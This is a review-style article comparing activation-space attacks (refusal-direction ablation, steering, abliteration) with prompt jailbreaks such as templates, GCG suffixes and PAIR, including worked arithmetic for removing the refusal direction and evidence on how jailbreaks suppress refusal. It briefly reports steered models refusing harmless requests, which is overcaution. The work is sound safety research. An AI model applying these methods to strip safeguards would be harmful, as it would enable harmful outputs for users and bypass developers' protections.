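# Activation-space and prompt-based jailbreaks compared across instruction-tuned, multimodal and reasoning models

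## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the access each attack needs

A jailbreak is an attack that makes an AI model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In the best-known jailbreaks of language models, the attacker rephrases, disguises or pads a request until the model answers it. In a less familiar kind, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating a reply. Researchers have tried both kinds on many of the same models, and comparing the results offers evidence about how deeply safety training changes a model. Understanding the comparison requires knowing how a chat model produces text, how it learns to refuse, and who can carry out each attack.

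### How a chat model produces text

A chat model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds the outputs of two components to each incoming vector. The first component, attention, draws in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the second, a small network, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for each further token of the reply.

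An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token. Activations change with the input and last only as long as the run. A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer adds to the activations. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An attacker can therefore interfere with the input, the activations or the weights.

### How a model learns to refuse

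The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model by training it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). Refusal training is the part of post-training that uses harmful requests paired with polite refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. It adjusts the model's weights until the model follows the same pattern on new requests.

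The pattern a model learns in refusal training may depend heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), compares two questions that ask for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one in neutral engineering language but refused the one whose wording hinted at a harmful purpose. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a similar effect across 27 models. When the testers kept the technical content of a terrorism-related request the same but gave research as the reason instead of an explicit wish to cause harm, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

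For GPT-5, OpenAI based safety training on whether the output is safe instead of on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan and colleagues describe using one reward model to score a reply for safety and another to score it for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, and multiplying the scores to get the training reward. A clearly unsafe reply therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, but a reply that gives only general, permissible information can still get a substantial one. This makes jailbreaks harder to measure, because a model trained this way often neither refuses nor fully complies.

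Both forms of training change how a model uses its knowledge. Removing that knowledge is a separate task, called unlearning, which has its own methods and documented failures. A model that refuses to explain a procedure may still have all the knowledge needed to explain it, so a jailbreak can succeed without supplying any new information.

### Three classes of model

Most jailbreak research concerns instruction-tuned text models, chat models that take text and immediately start answering in text. Multimodal models also take images or audio, which they convert into the same kind of vectors as text tokens and process together with the text in the same layers. Reasoning models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer. It consists of tokens like any others, and the final answer builds on it. Some developers also use the chain of thought for safety. For example, OpenAI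 trained o1 and o3 to reason about its written content policies before answering a sensitive request.

These classes increasingly overlap. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five open, instruction-tuned models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, all of which accept images. The three smallest also accept audio, and every model has a thinking mode that users can switch on. The same model can therefore appear as a text model in one study and a reasoning model in another, so a result for "Gemma 4" means little unless the reader knows which mode and type of input the testers used.

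### Where each attack acts

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about baking bread. A user types "How do I bake a loaf?" and the model refuses. The direct-request baseline is the share of such plain requests that the model answers anyway, and an attack has to get it to answer a larger share.

A prompt-based jailbreak changes the typed question. The attacker might set it inside a story, put it in code, add a string of odd characters, or approach the subject over several turns. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, sort these methods into families such as templates, encodings, misleading examples placed in the prompt, and prompts that a second language model writes and revises. With a multimodal model, the attacker can also put the question in a picture or alter the pixels of an innocent-looking one. All of these attacks change only the input,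 not the model's weights or the computations in its layers.

An activation-space attack leaves the question about the loaf unchanged. The attacker runs the model with added code that changes the activations between layers. The change often involves the refusal direction, along which the activations of refused and answered requests differ on average. The later layers then work from the altered activations, and the model writes out the recipe.

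Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from the activations during every run is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights once so that the model never produces that direction. A single edit therefore makes the effect permanent. People who publish models edited this way call the procedure "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for any change to activations or weights, including fine-tuning on examples of compliance.

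### What an attacker must have

Anyone who can send text to a model and read the reply can try a prompt, whether the model is closed (kept on the developer's servers) or open-weight (available for anyone to download). Changing activations requires control of the model's computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) matches attack techniques to levels of access, and the table below adapts its scheme to the attacks compared here.

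| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | On a closed model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a person or another model | Send text, read replies | Yes | Yes |
| Image or audio input | Send files | Where the product accepts them | Where the model accepts them |
| Prompt optimized with gradients | Compute how each change to the prompt shifts the model's output | Only by reusing a prompt found on another model | Yes |
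| Fine-tuning | Update the weights | Only where the provider offers it | Yes |
| Activation edit | Read and change activations during a run | Only with the developer's permission | Yes |

The third row is a partial exception to this division. Some of the strongest prompt attacks come from an automated search that uses gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Only someone with the weights can compute gradients, but anyone can paste the resulting prompt into a closed model and see whether it works there too. An activation edit can't be reused this way because a closed product doesn't let users change the model's activations.

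Developers of closed models can edit their models' activations, and could let outside auditors do the same without handing over a copy of the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Commercial interfaces do not offer this. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shared research host on which scientists can remotely edit the activations of very large models. The host saves researchers the cost of hardware, but its models are all open-weight, so it does not give them access to closed ones.

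### Why the difference in access matters for every comparison

Side-by-side results for the two attacks exist almost exclusively for open-weight models, because outsiders cannot run the activation-space attack on closed ones. Researchers also tend to choose small models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran its main tests on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, with additional runs at 32 and 70 billion. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 percent on a standard exam of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. Outsiders can therefore only infer whether findings from such models carry over to the most capable closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than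 a year behind the best closed ones, but the closed models may have had different safety training.

A closed model is usually queried as part of a system that includes other components, such as filters that screen requests and replies. An outsider who sees a prompt fail cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange, a problem that Casper and colleagues raise about outside testing in general. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines face no filters unless they install them. If prompts have a low success rate on a closed product and activation edits have a high one on an open model without filters, the difference may therefore reflect the filters as much as the attacks.

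Someone with the weights also has a smaller advantage: they can leave out the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers often place before the user's text and that may contain safety rules. When Arditi and colleagues left it out, the measured success of their attack rose several-fold on Meta's Llama 2 models but barely changed on Alibaba's Qwen models. A fair comparison has to state whether the prompt attacker could also omit the system prompt.

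Prompt testing is also limited, for open and closed models alike, because no search can cover every possible prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that some prompt could produce. This gives researchers a reason to study activation attacks even when their concern is a closed model that no outsider can edit. If activation attacks reveal weaknesses that prompts could also reach, they would give warning of prompts that nobody has yet discovered. Testing whether they reveal such weaknesses requires models that allow both kinds of attack.

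### The spread of models with refusal removed

The activation attack is already widely used on open-weight models, mostly in its permanent form. NPR reported in May 2026 that one large model-sharing hub listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). A counterterrorism research centre cited by NPR says abliterated models now outnumber models on the hub that lost their safeguards by other methods.

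A separate count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), suggests that the growth sped up in November 2025, when an automated tool appeared. Producers released about 89 original models with safeguards removed each month before then, and about 338 a month afterwards. In total, 10a Labs identified 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The two counts differ in scope because 10a Labs included models that people had fine-tuned to comply as well as abliterated ones. Its figures are approximate because a language model classified the listings in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand. Both sources still show a steep rise, which happened because removing refusals became easier. It once required a working knowledge of a model's internals, but Financial Times reporters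 did it to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their account in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Takedowns have limited effect, because copies persist in other accounts and on private machines. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared methods of removing refusal on ten base models and found that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusal removed. Two of the models in *Guardrails Under Test* had been deliberately stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the terrorism-related requests without a jailbreak prompt.

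## How editing activations stops a model refusing

Removing the refusal direction from many chat models' activations makes them answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and adding it has the opposite effect. Later studies have questioned whether refusal depends on one direction or several, what the direction represents, and how much of an edit's effect comes from disrupting the model in general.

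### Calculating the direction

To find the refusal direction, a researcher runs a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. For each request the researcher records the activation at the same layer and the same point in the input, then averages each set and subtracts:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Researchers call this calculation difference-in-means. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (7, 4) and (5, 2), and two harmless requests produce (1, 1) and (3, −1). The harmful mean is (6, 3) and the harmless mean is (2, 0), so their difference is r = (4, 3). The length of r is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

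The dot product r̂·x measures how far an activation x lies along this direction. It multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. For the activation (7, 4) it is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, and for the other harmful request it is 5.2. For the harmless requests it is 1.4 and 1.8, so this number alone separates the two groups.

Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's text to signal the model's turn. The researchers calculated a candidate direction for each marker at each layer by taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of request. They then tested every candidate on another 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that was most effective at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

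### Removing the direction and adding it

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

For x = (7, 4), the dot product is 8, so the part to remove is 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6.4, 4.8). That leaves x' = (0.6, −0.8). The dot product of r̂ with this new activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along the direction. The part of the activation at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

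Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, x' = x + αr, where α sets the strength and sign. With α = 1, the harmless activation (1, 1) becomes (5, 4). Its score along the direction is then 6.4, close to the harmful average of 6.6, so a model that relies on this score would tend to refuse. With α = −1, steering subtracts the direction, which tends to make refusal less likely. The table compares this with ablation.

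| Activation | Score along r̂ | Score after ablation | Score after subtracting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4), harmful | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 2), harmful | 5.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1), harmless | 1.4 | 0 | −3.6 |
| (3, −1), harmless | 1.8 | 0 | −3.2 |

Ablation sets every activation's score to zero. Steering lowers every score by the same amount, so one harmful request still scores higher than the harmless requests originally did, and the harmless requests end up with scores that none of the original activations had. This may help explain why Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed models' predictions of ordinary text less than steering did. But steering is more flexible because it can cause refusals as well as prevent them.

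The researchers steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the activations. The permanent weight edit used to make abliterated models has the same effect as this ablation.

### The finding on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested both edits on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). Without edits, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating one direction per model sharply reduced the refusals, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the new replies unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

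The attack needs no examples of harmful answers, and the researchers estimate that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5. It also does little damage to ordinary abilities. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, 11 of the 13 models scored within the margin of error of their original results. However, scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 points among the largest models of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which resemble the kinds of request that models refuse.

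Part of that loss seems to come from an imprecise choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a refusal direction with gradients instead of subtracting averages, and penalized any direction whose removal changed replies to harmless requests. Removing the directions they found stopped refusal about as effectively, but did 40 percent less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average. The difference between averages therefore probably includes some features unrelated to refusal.

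### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues described their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also called the work an existence proof and said their way of extracting the direction was probably not the best one. Their results show that removing a single direction can suppress refusal, but not whether other directions would work too.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) looked for several related directions. They recorded activations from 4,000 harmful requests and placed 16 points among them using a self-organizing map, a method that spreads a small grid of points over a cloud of data. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from each point gave 16 candidate directions. In the two-dimensional example, treating each harmful request as its own point would give the directions (5, 4) and (3, 2), which are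 very similar and average to r. A map with only one point would give r itself, so difference-in-means is a special case of this method.

The researchers then removed between two and seven of these directions at once. On all eight models they tested, the best combination had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the single direction. ASR is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, here a trained classifier, labels the model's response as compliant. Some gains were very large, such as the rise from 15 to 88 percent on Llama 3 8B.

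Some of this advantage probably reflects a more thorough search. For each number of directions, Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations on practice requests and kept the one that produced the most compliance, whereas the single direction came from a much smaller set of candidates. They also measured an ASR of zero for the single direction on Llama 2 7B and said they could not reproduce the 22.6 percent that Arditi and colleagues reported. Removing more directions also erases more information. On Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the average spread of activations among harmful requests from 5.85 to 1.25, so the directions may carry details about each request as well as a signal to refuse.

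Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether each direction works alone. They looked for cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding together non-negative amounts of a few basis vectors. In two dimensions, the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce a cone containing every direction between them, including (0.8, 0.6). The researchers trained the basis vectors so that any direction in the cone would stop refusals when removed and cause them when added. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest were less effective in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models.

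Many working directions could still belong to one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other. Removing one leaves the other untouched in the edited activation, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that it could weaken the other once later layers had processed that activation. They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other just as visible in the activations at every layer tested. Several refusal directions came close enough to meeting this standard to count as independent, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

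That additive effect is good evidence that refusal has more than one component, but it is not conclusive. The researchers trained all their directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated by ablating the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be. The studies support the claim that removing one direction can often stop most refusals, but not the stronger claim that refusal exists only along that direction. A developer who protects only one direction may therefore leave others open to attack.

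### Recognizing harm and refusing

The difference-in-means calculation also leaves the meaning of the direction unclear. It compares harmful requests, which the model normally refuses, with harmless ones, which the model normally answers, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and said they used the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

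Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two possibilities by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that follow it.

At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model would go on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the final marker, they grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. When the researchers left out the markers, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 percent.

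Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. On Llama 2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show how the directions differed.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. Adding a direction that represents harm should therefore change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should leave it at "No". Adding the harmfulness direction did change answers to "Certainly", and adding the refusal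 direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The same separation appeared after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of these requests stayed almost as close to the harmful group as before.

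Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) extended the idea beyond English in *Minionese*, giving three models translated requests in 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, the models often complied. Yet a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier came close to chance in the later layers. In some languages, then, the models seem to have had information about harm that did not trigger refusal, while in others they seem to have lacked much of that information. However, a classifier's success shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

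These results suggest that ablation can stop a model's assessment of a request from leading to refusal without changing the assessment. The evidence comes from small open models, and the question-and-answer test covers only a narrow form of judgment. A later section discusses whether different types of harmful request have separate refusal directions.

### Why an edit needs a random control

Some edits weaken refusal even though they weren't designed to. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with random vectors. The models complied with none of the harmful requests without steering, but random steering raised compliance to 1–13 percent, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random vectors and 100 requests, average compliance was 4.6 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 percent on Qwen2.5 7B.

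The models still worked normally in most respects. At the strength used for these averages, Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell by less than 1 percent. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and when people checked 100 replies it had marked as harmful, they disagreed with it on six.

A random vector is usually nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. In a space of d dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is about 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical similarity is about 1/64, or 0.016. Adding a random vector as long as the activation would typically shift the activation along the refusal direction by only 1/64 of its length. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering instead interferes with the computations that produce a refusal.

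Testing whether a concept plays a part in refusal requires comparing its vector with random ones, because random vectors alone produced 4.6 percent harmful compliance on Llama 3.1 8B. If adding the concept's vector to that model's activations raised compliance from 0 to 5 percent, the concept may have contributed almost nothing. A proper control uses many random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens, with the same requests and the same judge. Only an effect clearly beyond the random range is evidence about refusal in particular.

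Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them with a recognizable meaning. Of these directions, 817 led the model to comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests, and one of the most effective was associated with brand identity. The average compliance rate was 4.6 percent, the same as for random vectors, so the high count is not good evidence that most concepts in the model are connected to refusal. In a narrower test with a single harmful request and matched settings, the features did better than random vectors by 1 to 4 percentage points, so their meaning may add a small effect.

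Ablation needs a separate control, because removing a random direction does much less than adding a long random vector. On average, a random direction accounts for one part in d of an activation's squared length, where d is the number of dimensions in the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 0.02 percent. Wollschläger and colleagues included random vectors in their ablation tests, and the independent refusal directions they found did significantly better than the random ones. A stricter control would remove a direction that has no known link to refusal but along which activations vary a lot. Even so, random disruption on the scale Korznikov and colleagues measured could not explain the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues saw in several models.

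### Side effects of ordinary steering

Developers also use steering vectors for purposes unrelated to jailbreaking, such as reducing flattery or enforcing an output format. These vectors can change how a model responds to harmful requests, sometimes by far more than random vectors do. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for a range of traits by contrasting activations on multiple-choice answers that did or did not express each trait. They tested the vectors on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and two simple jailbreak prompts.

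Depending on the trait, steering raised ASR by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came when the researchers combined steering with a jailbreak prompt, while the effect on plain requests was usually below 15 points. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. Not all the traits were harmless, but none was explicitly about refusal.

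Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a developer adds the vector v = (−2, 1) to adjust a model's tone. Its dot product with r̂ is −1, so it unintentionally lowers every activation's refusal score by 1. On five of the six models, with one of the jailbreak prompts, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the vectors' effects, but on the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

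To test whether the overlap caused the changes, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering. In the example, this turns v into (−1.2, 1.6), which has no effect on the refusal score. The safety effects shrank by an average of only about 15 to 25 percent on the five larger models, though they should have disappeared if overlap with this one direction were the whole cause. The overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are risky than for explaining how they work. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on further directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers may recreate the part that was removed.

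Korznikov and colleagues found no such overlap. The 30 autoencoder features that most often led to harmful compliance had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. The two results may reflect different effects. The features raised compliance about as much as random vectors did, which general disruption could explain. Li and colleagues saw much larger changes, with some vectors weakening refusal and others strengthening it, and disruption cannot easily explain the strengthening.

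*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that developers might use, both built entirely from harmless data. One made models more willing to comply with requests, and the other encouraged them to reply in JSON, a structured data format. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised ASR on plain harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. This increase is less surprising given that the researchers built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, which is much of what defines a refusal direction. The JSON vector had no such connection to refusal, yet it raised ASR on Llama 2 7B from 0 to 11.5 percent. That increase is within the range that random steering produced on other models, so only a random control on the same model could show whether the formatting itself was responsible.

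Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model usually starts to refuse or answer. A reply that opens with compliant wording or a JSON bracket tends to continue as an answer, because each new token depends on those before it.

In this study the developer applied the steering, and the attacker could only send prompts. An automated prompt attack succeeded on 77 percent of harmful requests against the original Llama 2 7B, 95 percent with the compliance vector, and 89 percent with the JSON vector. A company that steered a closed model in a similar way could make the model easier to jailbreak for users without access to its activations.

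## What jailbreak prompts do inside a model

A jailbreak prompt also changes a model's activations, but indirectly, through the text the model reads. If very different prompts all succeed by weakening the refusal direction, they work much like directional ablation, and success rates for the two attacks measure the same weakness. Researchers have tested this by recording activations while models process successful jailbreaks. They found similar changes across dissimilar prompts, but also signs that prompts can lead to compliance in more than one way.

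### How attackers make the prompts

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts the prompts that can work on closed models into three groups: templates, prompts optimized using another model's gradients, and prompts that a language model writes. The groups differ in the resources they require and in whether one prompt works for many requests.

A template is a fixed framing, usually written by a person, with a space for the request. It might give the model a persona, set the request in a fictional scenario or demand a particular output format. Templates are universal attacks, because the attacker can insert any request. The main difficulty is inventing them, which *TASO* (2025) describes as dependent on human creativity and hard to scale. Reusing known methods takes little compute. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) needed only about 10 hours of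 GPU time to collect and judge replies to roughly 10,800 prompts based on 35 known attack methods.

The best-known gradient method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and keeps replacing them to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The final string usually looks like gibberish. The attacker needs a model's weights to run the search, which takes many rounds of computation.

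An attacker can optimize a suffix for one request or for several at once. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) report in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that optimizing for ten requests takes about as much compute as ten separate runs. They also found that suffixes made for one request often work on others. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most succeeded on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the best on 20 to 60 percent. In a smaller comparison, the average was 35 percent on Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 2 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. Universality is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the model.

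In the third group, an attacking model rewrites the request and sends it to the target, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model tries again. PAIR is a widely used version, and a related method, TAP, develops several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. These attacks need neither a human writer nor the target's weights, but they need repeated access to the target and computing time for the attacking model and the judge. The title of the 2023 paper that introduced PAIR gives the budget as twenty queries. The resulting prompt is usually specific to one request, so the attacker has to repeat the search for each new request.

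Arditi and colleagues classify ablation as a universal attack because the same edit applies to every request. Comparing it with PAIR or single-request GCG therefore means comparing one fixed edit with a method that adapts to each request.

### How optimized suffixes suppress refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B by running each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, activations for the requests alone were highly similar to the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. The optimized suffix reduced this similarity to about the level of harmless requests.

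The researchers then looked at the attention heads, the parts that make up each layer's attention component. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew mainly on the harmful request, but when the optimized suffix was added, they drew mainly on the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The researchers did not present this as a full explanation because they analyzed only one suffix on one small model.

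Ben-Tov and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they intervened on the model's attention. They took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked attention from the suffix to the marker tokens just before the reply. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. They also paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests and copied the attention outputs at the markers from each successful run into its failed counterpart. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The suffix therefore acts mainly through the markers, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether a model is about to refuse.

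Suffixes that worked on more requests also contributed more to the activations at the markers, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. When the researchers weakened the strongest 1 percent of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers, success on a test set of GCG prompts fell from 60 percent to 9 percent on Gemma 2 2B, 16 percent on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. General ability scores fell by about 2 points at most.

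These results suggest that an optimized suffix displaces the influence of the harmful request where the model would normally begin to refuse. Other prompts may work differently, because GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much at the markers as the other suffixes tested, including a hand-written jailbreak.

### What dissimilar jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak prompt, using 352 harmful requests and seven chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it.

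The main analysis covered four models that are relatively easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The vectors for different jailbreaks had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One represented translation into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness.

The researchers then tested whether the vector from one jailbreak could block another. They reran prompts that had succeeded while subtracting each vector from the activations. Average ASR on the four models fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left ASR at 57 to 71 percent. Even the vector from unreadable GCG suffixes blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary language. On three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak,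 the vectors left ASR at 0 to 18 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent for random vectors, although the researchers had only 37 to 50 successful prompts for each model.

The jailbreaks might all weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request less similar to this direction. When the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the blocking test, the vectors became much less effective on most models. The remaining attack success rate rose from 2 to 48 percent on Vicuna 13B and from 0 to 58 percent on Llama 2 13B. It rose only from 5 to 7 percent on MPT 7B, so the vectors blocked jailbreaks in that model mostly in some other way.

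The blocking test is imperfect evidence for a shared mechanism because most of the jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one adds to the harmfulness signal. Adding that signal can make models refuse even harmless requests, so subtracting a vector might stop a jailbreak that works in a different way. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen1.5 14B's score on a general-knowledge exam by up to 16 points, which suggests that the edit disrupted more than the jailbreak. The opposite test provides better evidence, since adding jailbreak vectors to runs without a jailbreak produced harmful compliance substantially more often than adding random vectors did.

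Jailbreaks that lowered perceived harmfulness more were also not consistently more successful. Some of those that lowered it most were not among the most effective, and one that lowered it relatively little on Qwen1.5 14B still succeeded 96 percent of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing perceived harmfulness is a central part of how jailbreaks work but not the only part.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

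Zhao and colleagues measured harm and refusal signals separately for optimized suffixes, templates and persuasive rewrites. Suffixes and templates generally weakened the refusal signal, though in some cases the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewrites sometimes shifted the harm signal to the harmless side. Measuring only a single harmfulness direction can hide these differences.

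In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, measuring both signals while the model read the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of its reply. The table shows the pattern in a late layer, and they report similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Prompt | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
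| Persona template | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Rewrite by another model | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The rewritten prompts are the hardest to explain by a single mechanism, because the model complied even though their refusal signal was strong before the reply began. Either this signal is not enough to cause refusal when the harm signal is weak, or the direction measured in that layer does not capture everything that affects refusal. Both signals returned during the reply, which suggests that the model often represents the content as harmful while writing it, but too late to stop the reply.

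Some disagreements between studies may come from small samples. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,507 prompts on Vicuna 7B, including jailbreaks from seven methods. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from harmless activations in one layer, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two groups, and about half the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side.

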